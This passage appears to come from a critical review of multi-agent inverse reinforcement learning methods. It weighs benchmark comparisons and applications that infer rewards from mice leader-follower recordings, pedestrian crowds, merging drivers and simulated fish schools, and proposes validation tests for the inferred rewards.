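Zhang and colleagues tuned all three methods themselves. They describe a comprehensive search but list the chosen settings only for MA-UITD, which used 6 reward features for *Simple Spread*, 128 for *Simple Push* and 10 for *Gems*. They don't say which score they used to choose the settings. If it was the return or the correlation with the true reward, an analyst with a real recording couldn't repeat the search. MA-AIRL also needs rollouts to train, so its scores don't show what it could do with a recording alone.

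All three games have two agents and few objects, and the correlations come from states that experts visited. The comparison doesn't test the inferred rewards in states that a deviating player would reach, or in games with a third agent whose behaviour the other two have to anticipate.

Results from other groups make the ranking of the two older methods, MAMQL and MA-AIRL, less certain. Tests by Haynam and colleagues and by Villin and Dimitrakakis both favoured MAMQL, but MA-AIRL did much better than MAMQL in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on *Simple Spread*. The results on *Gems* are hard to compare because the two versions have different rules. MAMQL reached 90% of the experts' return in Haynam and colleagues' version, where players keep collecting for 45 moves, and 72% in Zhang and colleagues' version, where the first gem ends the episode.

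*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares MA-AIRL with a version that exploits the symmetry between agents, using varying numbers of agents. In one task, where a swarm has to gather in one place, the paper examines the rewards inferred for an agent on the swarm's right-hand side. MA-AIRL's reward was higher for accelerating further right, away from the others, while the symmetric version's was higher for accelerating left. This result covers one agent at one moment and comes from the developers of the symmetric version. It also shows only immediate rewards, so reward shaping could explain the difference.

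No independent test of MA-UITD seems to have appeared yet.

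## Rewards inferred from animals, pedestrians and drivers

Researchers have to indirectly judge the rewards they infer from real animals or people. For example, they can test whether a reward predicts behaviour held out of training, or change the situation and check whether the subjects respond as the reward implies.

### Leaders and followers

Zhang and colleagues applied MA-UITD to recordings of mice from an experiment in *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Two mice forage in the same arena and earn a reward only if both go to the same reward zone. Over training, one mouse in each pair comes to lead and the other to follow.

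The recorded state consists of the positions of the two animals' necks, and an action is the distance and direction that a mouse's own neck moves. If the reward could depend on anything in the arena, the data would hardly constrain it, so Zhang and colleagues made it a sum of three parts:

$$r_i=f_i(x_i)+g_i(x_j)+h_i(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert).$$

The first part depends on the mouse's own position, the second on its partner's position and the third on the distance between them. MA-UITD learned all three from the recordings.

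The leaders' rewards depended mainly on their own location. The followers' rewards rose steeply when the partner was close, while the leaders' rose much less. The difference between followers and leaders was statistically significant at a distance of 0.07 (paired t-test, five pairs, P = 0.026).

This is weak evidence. With five pairs, a test that assumes only that the labels "leader" and "follower" are interchangeable can't give a P-value below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if all five pairs differ in the same direction. The lower value from the t-test depends on its assumption that the differences are normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for testing at a distance of 0.07. If they chose it after seeing the curves, the P-value is too low. They also mark the shortest distances as sparsely sampled but don't say whether 0.07 is one of them.

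Comparing two animals' rewards also requires a common scale, because otherwise a follower that makes fewer mistakes than its leader will seem to want everything more. Dividing each mouse's rewards by their range removes this problem, but the comparison then measures only how much closeness matters to each mouse relative to its other rewards.

### Is closeness a means to food?

The experimenters rewarded both mice for the same event, and a desire for that reward alone could produce both patterns. If the follower nearly always comes along, the leader can walk to a reward zone without waiting. The follower has to stay close because it gets food only where the leader goes. The leader's movements then depend on places, and the follower's on its partner. Fu and colleagues' method produced a similar result in the game of Chicken, where it inferred opposite preferences for two drivers with the same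 payoffs.

MA-UITD separates immediate rewards from later ones, so in principle it could attribute the follower's approach to the food that comes afterwards. But a sum of separate parts can't represent a reward for being in the same zone. Suppose an arena has two feeders and an empty corner, and a mouse cares only about food, which it gets when both mice are at the same feeder. If all nine combinations of positions are equally common, the closest sum is:

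| Where the two mice are | True reward | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Same feeder | 1 | 0.89 |
| Different feeders | 0 | 0.22 |
| One at a feeder, one in the corner | 0 | −0.11 |
| Both in the corner | 0 | 0.22 |

This fit adds 0.67 to the reward wherever the mice are together, so the mouse seems to enjoy company even in the corner. Adding a feature for "both mice in the same reward zone" would fix this, and the existing recordings are enough to try it. If the reward for closeness then disappeared, the mice probably stayed close to get food.

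Other experiments with mice leave both explanations open. In a lever-pressing task, *A new paradigm of learned cooperation reveals extensive social coordination* found more physical contact in a cooperative group than in a non-cooperative one. The cooperating mice also more often waited for their partner to arrive before pressing the lever, which suggests they wanted the partner there for the sake of the reward. *Dominance hierarchy regulates social behavior during spatial movement* compared mice foraging alone with mice foraging among littermates. Company changed their paths even after they had learned an efficient route to food, so mice can respond to each other in ways that don't seem necessary for getting food. However, they may have been competing or avoiding collisions rather than seeking company.

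A direct test would reverse the rule, so that the mice get food only when they go to different zones. If the test lasts long enough for old habits to fade, a follower that stayed close for the food should learn to keep away, while one that values company should still follow at least some of the time. Varying the amount of food would also show how much the follower values company. If it leaves its partner half the time when leaving earns two pellets and staying earns none, the softmax rule implies that it values company about as much as two pellets.

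Pairing two former leaders would test whether the difference lies in the animals or in their roles. If one of them starts to follow and its inferred reward for closeness rises, the role is the better explanation.

### What the features leave out

A reward based on the distance between two mice's necks can't capture a preference for having the partner ahead or behind, however much data the analyst has, because the distance is the same either way. The partner's position may matter to a follower, though. Cheng and colleagues found that the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, encodes the value of the partner's position relative to the mouse's own body. *Asymmetric prefrontal representations for leader–follower dynamics* (2026), which appears to be the journal version of their study, reports the same finding. *Dissecting the Neurocognitive Architecture of Joint Action*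 swapped the positions of the mice in another coordination task while keeping the pairs together, and also found that they coordinated relative to their own bodies.

The state also leaves out velocity. A follower can see which way its leader is running, but the state includes only the leader's position. The model therefore averages over leaders running in different directions, which makes the modeled follower's expectations vaguer than the real mouse's.

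Tian and colleagues' study of motorway merges has the same problem, because its rewards cover only progress, comfort and safety. If one driver brakes to avoid a collision and another brakes out of courtesy, the method can describe both only as cautious or unhurried. Adding a reward feature for the other driver's delay might reveal courtesy, but separating it from self-interest would probably require recordings of the same driver with different partners, as in the altruism model described earlier.

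### Pedestrians in a crowd

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) infers a separate reward for each pedestrian among people who cross each other's paths. Each reward has weights on the distance to the goal, the distance to other people and the effort of changing course. A game solver computes everyone's paths under the current weights, and the algorithm compares the average features of these paths with those of the recorded paths. If a person stays further from others in the computed paths than in the recorded ones, the algorithm reduces that person's weight on distance to other people. It then repeats the process for the next person, and continues until the weights settle.

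The method needs these computed paths at every step. It can work from a fixed recording only because Chandra and colleagues assume that people move at constant velocity, an approximation that earlier pedestrian studies found good enough for prediction.

The solver assumes that each person's choices are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on how sharply the cost rises around the chosen path. People mostly walk in straight lines at a steady speed, so the estimated cost is almost flat around their paths and the formula for the spread breaks down. Chandra and colleagues fix this by adding variance. They chose the amount by trial and leave its effect on behaviour as an open problem. The added variance weakens the link between a person's mistakes and rewards, which the inference relies on.

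They tested the method on public pedestrian datasets and on Speedway, their own recording of a busy campus junction. The table shows the average error along the predicted path and the error at its end, in metres, except for JRDB, which has a single error score. The ETH/UCY figures are averages over five scenes.

| | ETH/UCY | Speedway | SCAND | JRDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent IRL | 0.22, 0.36 | 0.26, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.67 | 2.64 |
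| Single-agent IRL | 0.52, 1.17 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.42, 0.85 | 4.25 |
| PECNet | 0.29, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.55, 1.20 | 3.94 |
| HST | 0.21, 0.37 | 0.35, 0.68 | not tested | 2.51 |

The abstract claims a more than twofold improvement over single-agent IRL on Speedway, but the errors there are only 35% and 25% lower. The improvement is more than twofold on ETH/UCY, where the crowds are sparser. If the advantage came from modelling how people react to each other, one would expect it to be larger on Speedway. The single-agent method uses one set of weights for everybody, so some of the advantage may come from letting the weights differ between people.

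Speedway is also a weaker test of interaction than you would expect from its 500 joint trajectories. Chandra and colleagues built them from 20 recorded paths, five in each of four directions, by combining paths from three directions at a time in every possible way. Unless the paths were all recorded at the same time, many combinations join people who never met and could not have reacted to one another. Each path appears in 75 of the 500 combinations, so a random split into training and test sets would almost certainly put every path in the training set.

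The low error shows that Chandra and colleagues' multi-agent IRL method predicts paths well. They also take it as a sign that the method recovers the true rewards most accurately, but PECNet and HST predict paths without inferring any reward, and HST does as well as multi-agent IRL on ETH/UCY and slightly better on JRDB. The experimenters could test the inferred weights by narrowing a walkway or asking people to hurry, and then predicting the new paths from the old weights.

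### Simulated fish that follow rules

Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023) study the movement of simulated fish schools in *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each of 25 swimmers turns away from neighbours that are very close, aligns with those at a middle distance and moves towards those further off. The researchers tuned these three distances to make the swimmers circle a common centre, a pattern called milling. They then kept 50 runs in which a measure of rotation, from 0 to 1, averaged more than 0.80.

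Wälchli and colleagues inferred one reward function for all 25 swimmers from these runs. Its inputs describe a swimmer's seven nearest neighbours and that swimmer's change of direction, so each swimmer receives its own reward. Learning took five million interactions with the simulator. The trained swimmers reached a rotation of about 0.8, and their rewards became more sensitive to direction once the mill had formed. The researchers conclude that the swimmers converge to a configuration they prefer.

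The recorded swimmers had no preferences, however. They moved according to three rules plus random noise, and the experimenters selected the runs with the most milling. The method still found a reward that reproduces this behaviour. A researcher with a recording of real fish could get the same result whether or not the fish were trying to mill. Keeping only the best examples makes it harder to tell whether milling is a goal, because a pattern that appears in every selected run is likely to look like one.

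The same study shows that a high score on an inferred reward can mislead an analyst who doesn't have the true reward. In a test with a simulated two-legged robot, the learned policy reached the highest total that the inferred reward allows, but only 65% of the true return.

### Checks that need no true reward

The four studies differ in what they needed besides recordings and in how their results were tested:

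| Subjects | Needed besides recordings | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | Nothing | Comparison of leaders and followers |
| Pedestrians | Assumed motion model and game solver | Error of predicted paths |
| Drivers | Model of how the cars move | Who yields in held-out merges |
| Simulated fish | Simulator | Rotation of the learned swarm |

Tian and colleagues' test is useful because it compares two accounts of the same drivers. The model with inferred reasoning levels made better predictions, which supports its account of the drivers' expectations as well as their rewards in a way that a single error score could not.

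Zhang and colleagues report no such prediction test for the mice. The test would have to hold back whole sessions or pairs, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and it should include behavioural cloning as a baseline. Even then, predicting a mouse's next step with MA-UITD would mostly test the successor features, which can match behaviour even if the inferred reward is wrong.

An analyst can test the inferred reward without a simulator by keeping it fixed and fitting new successor features to the held-out sessions with the temporal-difference loss alone. The new features show how much inferred reward followed each kind of movement. If the mice more often chose movements followed by more of this reward, the reward explains at least part of their behaviour. The test works only for movements the mice tried often enough.

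An even easier check is to refit the model with new random seeds, and separately on early and late sessions. MA-UITD's rewards for one player in the continuous version of *Simple Push* varied considerably between seeds. The mouse rewards might vary as much, so the difference between leaders and followers needs to hold across the refits. Comparing early and late sessions would also show whether the rewards changed as the roles developed. But a stable result can still be wrong, because leaving out a feature for the shared reward zone would distort every fit in the same way.

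Cheng and colleagues used a multi-agent IRL method to infer the values behind the mice's decisions, and could decode those values from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. In principle, brain recordings can distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour, because shaping a reward can change the values without changing the behaviour. But the values of a mouse that follows its partner will vary with the partner's position, which the same region encodes. The decoding supports the inferred values only if they explain the activity better than position and distance do.

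Cheng and colleagues also disrupted activity in this region. This impaired cooperation, especially when they disrupted followers, and changed how much weight the mice gave to their own and their partner's cues. The region therefore contributes to the decisions, but the mice may have valued closeness less, lost track of their partner or made more mistakes. Fitting rewards to sessions with and without the disruption could help distinguish these explanations. More mistakes would shrink all the inferred rewards in roughly the same proportion. If only the closeness reward fell, the mice could have either valued closeness less or lost track of their partner. The experimenters could separate these two by making the partner easier to track, for example with a sound that reveals its position.
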